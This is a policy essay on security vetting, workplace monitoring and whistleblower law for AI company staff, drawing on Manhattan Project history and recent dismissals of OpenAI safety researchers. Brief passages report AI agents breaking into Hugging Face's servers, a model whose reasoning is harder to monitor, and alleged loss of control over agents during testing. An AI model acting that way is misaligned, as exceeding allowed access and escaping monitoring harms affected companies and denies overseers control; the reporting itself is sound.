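A stricter regime might also have kept the project from building the bomb in time. If the Army had refused everyone with a Communist past, it would have kept out Fuchs, May and Greenglass, but it would also have lost Oppenheimer, and perhaps much of the British mission if London had taken offence. American scientists were almost unanimous that they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. Groves believed he was in a race with Germany, and he could reasonably accept some risk for three years. An AI company may feel that it is in a race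 every year. If it makes Groves's kind of exception each time, its vetting will be no stricter than his, and it won't be able to justify the risk as a short wartime measure.

Germany and Japan learned little about the bomb, which supporters of strict security credit to the Manhattan Project's security regime, but neither country properly tested it. The FBI had broken up the main German spy ring in the United States in 1941, before the Army took over the project, and neither country had anything like the Soviet Union's supply of sympathisers in American universities. China's intelligence services resemble the Soviet Union's more than wartime Germany's, because they have many more ways to reach researchers at American AI companies. The ideological parallel is looser. Fuchs thought the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb, and an AI researcher might feel the same about a technology that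 one country is keeping to itself, without any loyalty to the country that receives it.

The Manhattan Project also needed surprise only until August 1945, and the US government published a technical history of the work, the Smyth Report, within days of bombing Nagasaki. An AI company's secrets expire too, but it keeps making new ones, so the strain on its staff would not end with any particular model.

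AI companies could copy all of Los Alamos's internal security and still lack the sources that exposed the atomic spies. Investigators found Fuchs and Hall by reading Soviet cables, May through a defector, Greenglass through Gold, and Seborer through an informant. MI5's surveillance of individuals, including Fuchs, did much worse. It trailed the Austrian scientist Engelbert Broda and opened his letters while he was giving Moscow Britain's atomic research, but never caught him, according to History News Network's *The spy who started the Cold War*. Only governments can collect intelligence on whoever receives a leak, so the threat reports promised under NSPM-11 could be more useful than help with vetting. But they would have to arrive much faster, because codebreakers took about five years to identify Fuchs from a 1944 cable, and a stolen training method would be worth almost nothing by then.

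## What the law lets employers and governments do

An AI company's authority over its staff comes mostly from the contracts they sign, whereas the Army could open letters at Los Alamos under wartime powers. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, most jobs are "at will", meaning a company can dismiss people without giving a reason. It can also make many security rules a condition of employment. But state and federal statutes prohibit some measures even if the employee agrees to them.

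### Background reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Under section 1786.16 of California's Civil Code, an employer that wants such a report from a screening firm must first tell the candidate so in a separate document, describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, and get written consent. A candidate who ticks a box to request a copy must receive it within three business days of the employer receiving the report.

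A California employer that rejects someone because of an investigative consumer report has to tell them so and explain that they can dispute the report, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. A candidate can claim $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, for a violation, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023).

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that these duties stop companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer and a co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. His worry is reasonable, since a planted agent who read the report would learn which ties the investigator had found or missed.

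ICRAA leaves companies more room than Lyons suggests. The duty to send a copy applies to the screening firm's report, so a company could buy the facts from the firm and write its own assessment. It could also do the research itself. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (California)* points out that ICRAA, unlike the equivalent federal law, covers employers who run their own checks. But the section on those checks, 1786.53 of the Civil Code, concerns public records, which the Act defines as records of matters such as arrests, convictions, lawsuits and tax liens. The definition does not list patents, company registers or conference programmes.

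The disclosure rules in California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) don't apply when an employer suspects the person of wrongdoing. Google would not have needed Linwei Ding's consent to commission a report on him once it suspected him of taking files. ICRAA therefore restricts the screening of candidates much more than the investigation of suspected wrongdoing.

Under ICRAA, screening firms may not report convictions more than seven years old, as the California Court of Appeal (2022) explained in a case about a man Amazon had offered a job. The limit does not apply when a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for older records, so a federal rule requiring such checks for certain AI jobs could lift it without any change to ICRAA.

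### Questions, credit checks and polygraphs

A company that adopted the SL5 Task Force's Private SF-86 could not lawfully copy every question on the government's form, particularly those on mental health. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical questions before a job offer, and an employer who asks an existing employee a medical question must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A company that repeated the mental health questions every 13 to 18 months would have to justify them for each role. California also bars most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use, but exempts jobs that need a federal clearance.

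Two other state rules limit checks on candidates, according to the human resources association SHRM. With limited exceptions, employers may not demand the passwords to an applicant's email or social media. They also may not require fingerprints that they plan to give to a third party who could use them against the applicant. Financial checks are easier because, although California restricts employers' use of credit reports, it makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover most AI researchers.

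The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, and from using the results of one. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), the ban includes voice stress analysers and similar devices that judge a person's honesty. An AI tool that scored candidates' truthfulness from their voices could plausibly count as a lie detector. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, employees cannot sign these rights away in a contract except when settling a legal claim.

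A private employer may request a polygraph when it is investigating a specific loss, including the theft of trade secrets. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart B—Exemptions*, the employee must have had access to what was lost, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion of that person. The employer must explain its reasons in writing at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays. Access alone is not enough for suspicion, so OpenAI could not have tested everybody who was able to enter the conference room where it found the recorder. OpenAI probably could have asked Abdulrahman Alfozan to take a test once a camera had recorded him looking behind the television.

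OpenAI still couldn't have made him take the test, because section 432.2 of California's Labor Code bars employers from demanding a polygraph as a condition of keeping a job. Employers must also tell staff in writing that they can refuse before asking them to take one. Seyfarth's *Prohibited Polygraph Provides Pecuniary Possibility for Plaintiff-Employee* (2025) describes the case of a marijuana grower that tested its staff after a burglary and dismissed a man who failed. A jury awarded him $100,000, and a state appeal court upheld the verdict in 2025, ruling for the first time that a breach of section 432.2 can support a claim for wrongful dismissal.

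### Nationality and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin in hiring, pay, promotion and work assignments. The Immigration and Nationality Act limits discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents, according to the Department of Justice. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, and people on ordinary work visas don't have it.

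The deemed-export rule does not cover the people whom the immigration law protects, so export controls give a company no reason to turn them away. In *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), the Justice Department wrote that its investigators had found employers breaking the immigration law because they misread export rules. In a separate set of answers for employers, the Department of Justice (2024) wrote that those rules contain no hiring requirements.

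In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in a settlement with the Justice Department after requiring permanent residents to provide foreign passports as part of its export compliance checks. The department sued SpaceX the same year for allegedly discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying for jobs, but dropped the case in 2025 under the Trump administration.

A company may limit hiring to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it to. A company that adopted the single-country clearance rule at RAND's ISL5 on its own initiative, and refused to hire permanent residents for those jobs, would probably break the law. It is less clear whether the company could hire them but keep them off the project, because the provision in the U.S. Code covers hiring and dismissal but not assignments. Permanent residents kept off the project could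 still sue under Title VII if they thought the rule was a cover for excluding people from a particular country.

Title VII also protects visa holders from discrimination based on national origin, and some courts have read a Reconstruction-era civil rights law as protecting non-citizens in private contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court in San Francisco let an American sue Meta under the same law for allegedly preferring visa holders. A company that locked out all its foreign staff without a government order would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk.

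Title VII has a national-security exception that lets an employer refuse to hire someone who has not met a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. The exception would not cover a requirement the company set itself.

The "substantive contacts" test that Just Security recommends is much safer, provided that the company asks everybody in the same role the same questions. Investigating the foreign ties of only its Chinese-born researchers would be discrimination by national origin. Even a neutral test might reject a far larger share of Chinese Americans than of other people. They could then challenge it under Title VII, and the employer would have to show that the test is related to the job and necessary. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

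Using screening software does not remove an employer's liability for discrimination. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that a federal court has allowed discrimination claims over the software company Workday's screening tools to proceed, and that employers who use such tools may be liable as well as the vendor. Another case, against Eightfold AI, tests whether federal consumer-reporting law covers AI-generated applicant scores. If the plaintiffs win, a firm that sold insider-risk scores for job candidates might have to follow federal disclosure rules as well as California's.

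### Reading messages and recording conversations

The federal Wiretap Act, under which prosecutors charged Alfozan, makes it a crime to secretly intercept calls, private conversations or electronic messages in transit. Two exceptions cover most monitoring by employers. The first allows interception if one party consents, so a clear policy that staff have accepted is usually enough. The second lets the provider of a communications service monitor it as far as necessary to protect the provider's rights or property.

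The Stored Communications Act protects messages after they arrive, but it exempts the service provider. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an appeals court accepted that an insurance company could search an agent's email on its own server. The exemption doesn't extend to private accounts. In 2008, a New York court ruled against a fitness company that used a password saved on a work computer to read a former employee's Hotmail messages.

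Many AI companies use outside services such as Slack, so they may not legally count as the provider of their employees' messaging. Employee consent is then a safer legal basis for reading messages. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that a pager company had broken the Stored Communications Act by giving a city transcripts of its employees' messages, even though the city paid for the pagers.

California is stricter about recording. Everyone in a confidential conversation has to consent, and anyone recorded illegally can claim $5,000 per violation. A policy signed by staff doesn't cover outsiders such as suppliers, so a company that records calls or uses AI to transcribe meetings has to tell them as well. In June 2025 the state senate voted to exempt recording for a "commercial business purpose", but the bill stalled in the Assembly that summer.

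After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera, which was easier to defend legally if it recorded no sound. California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the state, but in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) the state's supreme court made claims about cameras hard to win. A children's home had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The court agreed that this intruded on the two women who worked in the office by day, but refused them damages because the home had limited the recording and had a good reason for it.

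Employees who use company systems for private matters have little protection if the company has warned them that their messages are not private. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California woman emailed her lawyer from her work account about suing her employer. The court let the employer use the emails as evidence because its policy had given staff that warning.

Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees of larger companies the right to see, correct and sometimes delete the personal information their employer holds. The state's attorney general considers this to include conclusions the company has drawn about a person, so an employee might be able to ask for their insider-risk score. A company can refuse some requests, such as a request to delete records it needs for security.

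New state regulations under the same privacy law took effect in January 2026. From 1 January 2027, companies must notify people before using software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring, suspension and dismissal. This rule would cover a company that automatically suspended staff whose scores crossed a threshold, but probably not one where an analyst examined each case and had authority to overrule the score.

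### Discussing working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who talk to each other about pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give staff the impression that they are spying. The Meta employees who petitioned against the recording of their computer activity were probably exercising this right. The law excludes supervisors, so some research leads are not covered. It also doesn't entitle employees to reveal technical secrets, such as a training recipe, when they discuss working conditions.

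A company can lawfully scan for protected documents, but a search for messages that mention "union" or "petition" would be hard to defend. Confidentiality agreements are also risky if staff could reasonably read them as banning them from discussing their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, whose majority usually shifts with the presidency, has repeatedly changed its test for such rules.

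In 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel urged the board to presume that intrusive electronic monitoring is unlawful when it would tend to discourage employees from organising. Her successor withdrew that memo in February 2025. The statute did not change, but the board's lawyers became less likely to bring such cases. Under California law, employers may not stop staff from disclosing their working conditions.

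### Searches, housing and life after the job

A company can search bags at the exit if staff know about the rule, though it may have to pay them for the wait. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), California's supreme court ruled that Apple owed shop workers wages for time spent in mandatory bag checks. This would matter little for salaried researchers, but it could matter for the guards, cooks and cleaners at a secure site. In *Mendiola v. CPS Security* (2015), the same court ruled that guards who had to stay overnight in trailers on building sites were owed pay for their on-call hours, including time asleep.

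A company could make living on site a condition of access, as it could require travel approval, and could reassign or dismiss anyone who broke the rules.

California also voids most agreements not to join a competitor. The SL5 Task Force's proposed restrictions on people leaving the most sensitive jobs could therefore require them to keep secrets but could not stop them from joining a rival. California courts have refused to block a move merely because the new job would inevitably draw on what the person knows. To block it, the former employer would need evidence that the person had taken a secret or threatened to.

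### When the government takes part

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, binds the government and not private employers, but it can apply to a company that acts for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), railway companies tested crews for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the rules had removed legal obstacles to testing and officials wanted access to the results. The court upheld the tests on grounds of railway safety.

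Partnerships with "willing" AI companies under the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 could raise the same issue. If officials only taught a company what to look for, its monitoring would probably still count as a private search, but if they chose whose messages the company read and received the results, an employee could argue that the government had conducted the search.

A government employee who challenged a search of their work messages would often lose. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department read transcripts of a sergeant's messages on a work pager to find out whether the pager's monthly limit was too low. Of the 456 messages he sent or received on duty in one month, at most 57 concerned work, and some were sexually explicit. The Supreme Court assumed that he had some right to privacy, but unanimously found the search reasonable because it had a genuine work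 purpose and a narrow scope. The department had looked at only two months of messages and removed those he sent off duty. An AI model that continuously read every employee's messages for the government would be much harder to defend on that reasoning.

*NASA v. Nelson* (2011) is the closest case to vetting AI researchers. Twenty-eight contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, objected to new background checks. None of them did classified work. The government asked the employees about recent drug treatment and asked their references open-ended questions about the employees' honesty and stability. As in earlier cases, the Supreme Court assumed a right to privacy without deciding that one exists. It ruled unanimously for NASA, finding the questions reasonable for an employer and noting that federal law limited what the government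 could do with the answers. That law would not apply to a private company that collected the same information.

Courts defer even more when the government refuses a security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. Courts have since applied the ruling to many discrimination claims, although they may still hear claims that the government violated the Constitution.

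Employees can still challenge the company's own conduct. Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, sued the defence company Raytheon after it dismissed him for lacking a clearance, claiming that it had kept other engineers who had lost theirs. A federal appeal court ruled in 2011 that it could hear his case because he was questioning Raytheon's decision and not the government's, but he lost for lack of evidence. AI companies that relied on government recommendations would need to treat everyone who received a negative recommendation alike.

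Government involvement would also allow polygraphs that a company may not conduct. The federal ban exempts counterintelligence tests that the government gives to employees of Defense Department contractors. On its face, the exemption covers all of a contractor's employees, not only those who work on the contract. The general ban on using test results still seems to apply to the company.

EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights also protect non-citizens in the United States. EPIC was writing about the government's use of AI, but the wording would matter just as much to foreign researchers whom agencies helped to vet.

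### Offices in Europe

European staff have a stronger claim to privacy at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer for using its internet connection for private purposes. It had recorded about a week of his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, on a Yahoo Messenger account he had set up to answer customers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect him. He knew that private use was against the rules, but the company had not told him in advance how far it would monitor him or that it might read the content of his messages.

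In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights told national judges to consider the notice given, the extent of the monitoring, the employer's reasons, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. American companies with offices in London or Paris therefore cannot rely on a general warning that staff should expect no privacy. Employers can still investigate real suspicions. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden filming at a supermarket where managers had good reason to suspect theft.

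### Proposals to change the law

Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA and give companies, particularly technology companies, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Just Security proposes overriding only the procedural requirements that obstruct vetting, and only for defined sensitive AI roles, leaving the state's protections in place for everyone else.

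The strongest objection is that letting candidates see their reports is the best way to correct errors. Many different Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator could easily attribute one Wei Zhang's job at a military university to another. The candidate would notice the mistake immediately, but the company might never find out. Keeping reports inside the company also makes discrimination harder to prove.

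Just Security's other suggestion is for the government to recommend whether a candidate should get access. ICRAA would probably not apply to these recommendations, because it regulates firms that sell reports. The candidate might then have neither the rights in ICRAA nor the appeal rights that come with a clearance decision.

If Congress does override ICRAA, it should require companies to tell rejected candidates which facts they relied on and to show an independent reviewer anything they withhold. Employers have a weak case for a broader override if they can still commission their own research.

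The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, now in Congress, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026). Epstein Becker Green reported that the draft of the most comprehensive federal AI bill would leave states in charge of how employers use AI. Neither account suggests a change to California's rules on background reports.

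Congress could also help companies without reducing employees' rights. Lyons proposes making it a crime to knowingly accept money from foreign recruitment programmes that the government has designated, so that prosecutors would not have to prove the theft of a particular secret. Companies can already dismiss most people for hiding such payments, but the designations would give them a clear public list to check. Lyons also proposes tax credits for companies' counter-espionage programmes, and protection instead of prosecution for Chinese researchers who report that their government is pressuring them. Protection seems especially useful, because vetting and monitoring do little for someone who wants to refuse a foreign government but is afraid to.

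### What a company can impose

The table shows the position of a private AI company in California.

| Measure | Legal position | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Background report from a screening firm | By contract | Written consent, and a copy if the candidate wants one |
| Questions about foreign ties and outside work | By contract | Same questions for everyone in the role |
| Credit checks | By contract | Jobs with access to trade secrets, and a few other kinds |
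| Compartments and two-person access | By contract | No assignments based on national origin |
| Monitoring work accounts and devices | By contract | Clear notice; no spying on staff who organise |
| Searches at the exit | By contract | Hourly staff may be owed pay for the wait |
| Travel approval and living on site | By contract, though largely untested | Staff remain free to leave |
| Checks against intelligence files | Needs government authority | Agencies decide what to share |
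| Security clearances | Needs government authority | Courts rarely review a refusal |
| Hiring only citizens | Needs government authority | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract must require it |
| Polygraphs to screen staff | Barred for the company | Federal agencies may test some contractors' staff |
| Secretly recording private conversations | Barred | Everyone in the conversation must consent |
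| Logging in to private accounts without permission | Barred | Investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the messages |
| Rejecting people for their national origin | Barred | Applies to visa holders too |
| Banning staff from joining a competitor | Barred | Duties to protect trade secrets continue |

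## Effects on dissent and whistleblowing

A company can use the logs it may lawfully keep on its staff to find a spy, but the same logs can also expose an employee who has warned a regulator, a journalist or an outside evaluator, because both have taken information out of the company. The employer is the first to judge whether someone is a spy or a whistleblower, even though the warning may be about the employer.

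Suppose a researcher believes that managers have misreported the result of a dangerous test. She opens 40 files about it on a Sunday and calls a state official on Monday. Behaviour analytics would flag the file access, and to an analyst who didn't know about the call, it would look like preparation for theft. Compartments also make her easier to identify, because if only 12 people knew about the test, an anonymous report about it has only 12 possible authors.

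### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Before he called for guarded research sites, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states, especially China, from stealing its model weights and main research insights. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. He says that sending it angered the company's leaders, that he received a formal warning, and that a human resources employee called his worry about Chinese espionage racist.

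OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he describes as normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him that the memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

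An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared the document, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired somebody else for doing the same. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who sent drafts to outsiders, which it has not published. Other employees shared his worry about security and had warned managers and the board about gaps even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

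### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. This gave safety researchers reason to worry, because they read a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs that it is about to misbehave. OpenAI began an investigation because someone seemed to have leaked part of a model's design.

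Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says security staff then called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

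Two of the three had jobs that involved talking to outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, in July. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni was promoting an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

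According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models.

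Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, that she had been using that access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it, which they failed to do. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. A company spokeswoman later said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its complaint against Wang unclear.

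OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI has since spoken of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

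An employer can have good reasons for not publishing evidence against former staff, particularly if the evidence is secret. But without it, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired people for mishandling secrets or for inconvenient criticism. They can't settle the question from the Signal chats, because a spy would turn on disappearing messages, but so would a careful researcher who didn't want a stolen phone to expose a sensitive investigation. Disappearing messages also deleted anything in the chats that might have cleared the former staff. A company that wants its staff to work with evaluators should give them an approved channel that keeps records, and tell them in writing that they must use it.

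The researchers asked for rules of this kind, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The Democrats' letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast.

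### Szilard's petition and Oppenheimer's hearing

The Manhattan Project also had dissenters, and its secrecy gave officials ways to handle them quietly. In 1942 General Groves drafted an order to intern Leo Szilard as an enemy alien, which the Secretary of War refused to sign, and Army agents later followed him. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had learned the surrender terms and refused them.

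Szilard gave the petition to Arthur Compton instead of leaking it, and Compton passed it to the Army on 24 July. It reached the Secretary of War's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, while Truman was still at the Potsdam conference. There is no sign that Truman ever saw it. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate a copy. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it as secret, and a security officer warned him that he could lose his job and face prosecution, although the petition revealed nothing about how the bombs worked.

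Faster delivery of Szilard's petition would probably not have changed Truman's decision, since a panel of leading scientists had already advised his officials that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the atomic bomb. But Szilard had followed the rules, and the people he was trying to overrule controlled the only permitted route to the president.

Officials used the clearance system itself against Oppenheimer. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Most of the charges concerned Communist associations that the Army had known about when Groves cleared him ten years earlier. Another charge was that he had opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although the commission had appointed him to give this kind of advice. The FBI tapped his telephone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers. At the hearing in 1954, the commission's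 lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyer could not see.

The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The case against him had some substance, because he had lied to security officers about his friend Haakon Chevalier. The commission's majority said that it relied on his character and associations, not his views on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because, she said, the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

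Nearly everyone's vetting file contains something that an official could later use against them. If companies repeated screening as often as the draft SL5 standard proposes, a manager who disliked someone's advice would have frequent chances to reopen that person's file.

### Evidence that monitoring silences people

Nobody has measured whether security monitoring makes AI researchers less likely to raise concerns. The best-known studies of "chilling effects", in which people avoid lawful behaviour because someone may be watching, concern government surveillance of the public.

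Jonathon Penney (2016) studied views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about the National Security Agency. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison, although reading about terrorism is legal. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US air strikes. Among participants who thought the surveillance justified, those who believed they held a minority view were less willing to speak. Stoycheff's study is closer to the situation at an AI company, where a dissenter usually disagrees with colleagues and managers, but a hypothetical Facebook comment carries much less risk than dissent that could end a career.

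One workplace experiment suggests that people hide useful knowledge when managers can see them. Ethan Bernstein (2012) hung curtains around some production lines in a Chinese mobile-phone factory. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent, partly because workers could use better methods they had been hiding from supervisors. If every early doubt goes into a searchable log, a researcher who notices a fault in a safety test might similarly keep quiet until sure of it.

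Fear of punishment probably deters staff from speaking up more than monitoring does. In a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. OpenAI's staff spoke freely while the company was reportedly using an AI model to search their messages for leakers. Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everybody, and Korbak that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition to slow AI development.

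Since the dismissals, Korbak has said that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But his claim is plausible, because people can't tell what is safe to say when dismissals are unexplained.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the most specific protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting that it has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is, roughly, one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large companies must also provide an anonymous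 internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If employees show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI could not meet that standard in court just by citing a breach of trust.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore not cover Korbak's messages to METR, although it might cover the warnings he gave inside OpenAI if he reasonably believed the danger was serious enough. The act also leaves out contractors and most engineers. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not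 illegal.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Without full records, investigators would depend heavily on what the company's staff are willing to tell them.

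A bill in Congress would offer wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees anywhere in the country. It would protect reports of dangers to public safety even where no law has been broken, and reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo would fit the second description well. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other federal legislation could weaken California's rules. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill that would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He lists safety plans, evaluations and incident reports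 among the affected requirements, but not whistleblower protections, so the effect on those in SB 53 is uncertain.

Nondisclosure agreements can't lawfully prevent all whistleblowing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting it about possible securities violations.

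OpenAI's contracts caused a dispute over these limits in 2024. In May, Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, and OpenAI dropped the condition. In June, current and former staff asked AI companies for stronger whistleblower protection, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The next month, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether the company did the same.

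Security specialists have their own reason to want whistleblower protections, because colleagues are often the first to notice a spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the basic measures of ISL2, but describe it as a way to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. A company could meet that wording with a hotline for suspicious behaviour and offer nothing to an employee who thinks a model is dangerous. Under RAND's ISL4, the company would also review staff publications and media contacts and set rules for their social media use, which would give it advance notice of most public criticism.

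### When a warning helps a rival

The case for strict secrecy is that employees cannot always judge what a disclosure gives away, and good motives may not limit the damage. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall volunteered to spy out of political conviction, and each could have called himself a whistleblower. In 2011 WikiLeaks published the full text of the diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning had copied, including the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.

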